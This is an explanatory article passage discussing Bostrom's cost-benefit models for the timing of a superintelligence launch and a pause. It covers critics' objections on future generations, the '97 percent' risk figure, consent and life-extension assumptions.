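Critics reply that many of Bostrom's 14 harms, such as cheating or work moving elsewhere, are failures to achieve a pause and don't show that a successful pause would be harmful. That is true, but any pause a government chooses might fail. The greater weakness is that Bostrom assigns no probabilities to the harms and doesn't compare them with the harm of not pausing. He does mention that calls for a pause might bring more money for safety research even if they fail.

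Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which a leading developer uses up its own lead. It needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates the lead at only a few months. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were roughly of this kind. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer but would also be harder to end.

### People who are not yet born

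In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting future people. If humanity survives, it could last for billions of years and settle other galaxies. For a utilitarian who counts all those lives, a delay of a few decades loses very little of their total value, while extinction loses nearly all of it. Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If only people now alive count, the same reduction justifies a delay of a little over a year, because about 0.8 percent of them die each year.

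The papers don't contradict each other, since they start from different ethical views. Bostrom had also planned to calculate the best date with future people included, but he left this out for length and said he might never do it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because he says it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as the output of a calculation. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first. Bostrom answered similar complaints by saying that philosophers routinely work out what a position implies without endorsing it, and that he had done the same for the opposite view in earlier papers.

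The results of Bostrom's basic model depend heavily on how much people value later generations. In one case, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If people would give up a tenth of their own expected years for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

The person-affecting view also has a well-known problem. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit describes a woman who can conceive a child now who would live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, she hasn't made things worse for the first child, who would otherwise never have existed, so a strict person-affecting view struggles to explain why she should wait. The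 example shows that people care how well future generations live, but it doesn't show that failing to create them is bad, which is the point in dispute about extinction.

Supporters of the person-affecting view find the alternative worse, because if trillions of possible people count as much as those now alive, the deaths of billions hardly affect the total. They also argue that most people care far more about themselves, their parents and their living children than about the distant future, as their spending and their governments' budgets show. A 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues partly supports them. When asked plainly, people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed most of humanity. More people rated it as uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

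One supporter would give existing people even more weight than the paper does, but he conceded that his case for faster development depends largely on the risk being low. A person-affecting view alone does not support faster development, because an AI catastrophe would kill existing people too.

### Why 97 percent is not a recommendation

Bostrom writes in a note that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that the simplest model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first is worse if future generations matter at all, because the survivors in the second could have descendants.

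Bostrom replied that the first model was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, although the paper lists that figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that choosing people to kill may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same.

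This answers people who quote 97 percent as Bostrom's advice, but it addresses only part of the objection. The later models also recommend launching at risks that most people would find appalling. Someone who objects to killing 19 percent of humanity for the benefit of the rest is unlikely to be satisfied by a reduction from 97 percent.

Häggström also points out that a heart patient decides whether to have the operation, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. He thinks a launch should require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom told another critic that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it, just as an adviser can help a patient who has the final say. He also expects that the real decision will probably not be made in the most legitimate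 way. That is a reason to inform whoever decides, but the people at risk would still have no say.

People also want things that a count of good years leaves out. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world to be one they understand, or humanity to continue. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He suggests AI could make the world easier to understand by explaining it better. He accepts that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the analysis he set aside.

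Death is also the worst possible result in the models. Some readers fear that a few people could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently, or that an AI could keep people alive in misery. If such outcomes are likely enough, the surgery comparison fails, because a failed operation could leave the patient worse off than the disease would.

### How much rests on the medicine

Superintelligence might not be the only way to lengthen lives, and Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people learned that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face less risk of death than in ten years at today's rates. By his basic formula, even halving the death rate would lengthen the eight-month wait to more than six years.

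Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, although he models safety progress in great detail. He replied that research on ageing has been slow, and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which is another reason to pause late. Some critics suggest preserving people's bodies or brains so that a later civilisation might revive them. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that present methods work, but very few people sign up.

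Superintelligence might also produce medical treatments late or not at all. Clinical trials and shortages of data could slow them, as they slow other medical research. A ten-year lag between the launch and the treatments would do little to reduce the harm of waiting, because each year's delay in launching would still postpone the treatments by a year. The harm of waiting would fall more if the treatments never arrived.

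Suppose a safe superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise would not extend it at all. In the simplest model, people should still accept a risk of up to 77 percent, because even a small chance of such a long life outweighs a large risk. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the limit falls to about 7 percent. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life, and who values distant years less, can therefore share Bostrom's concern for existing people and still reject a launch at risks far below 97 percent.
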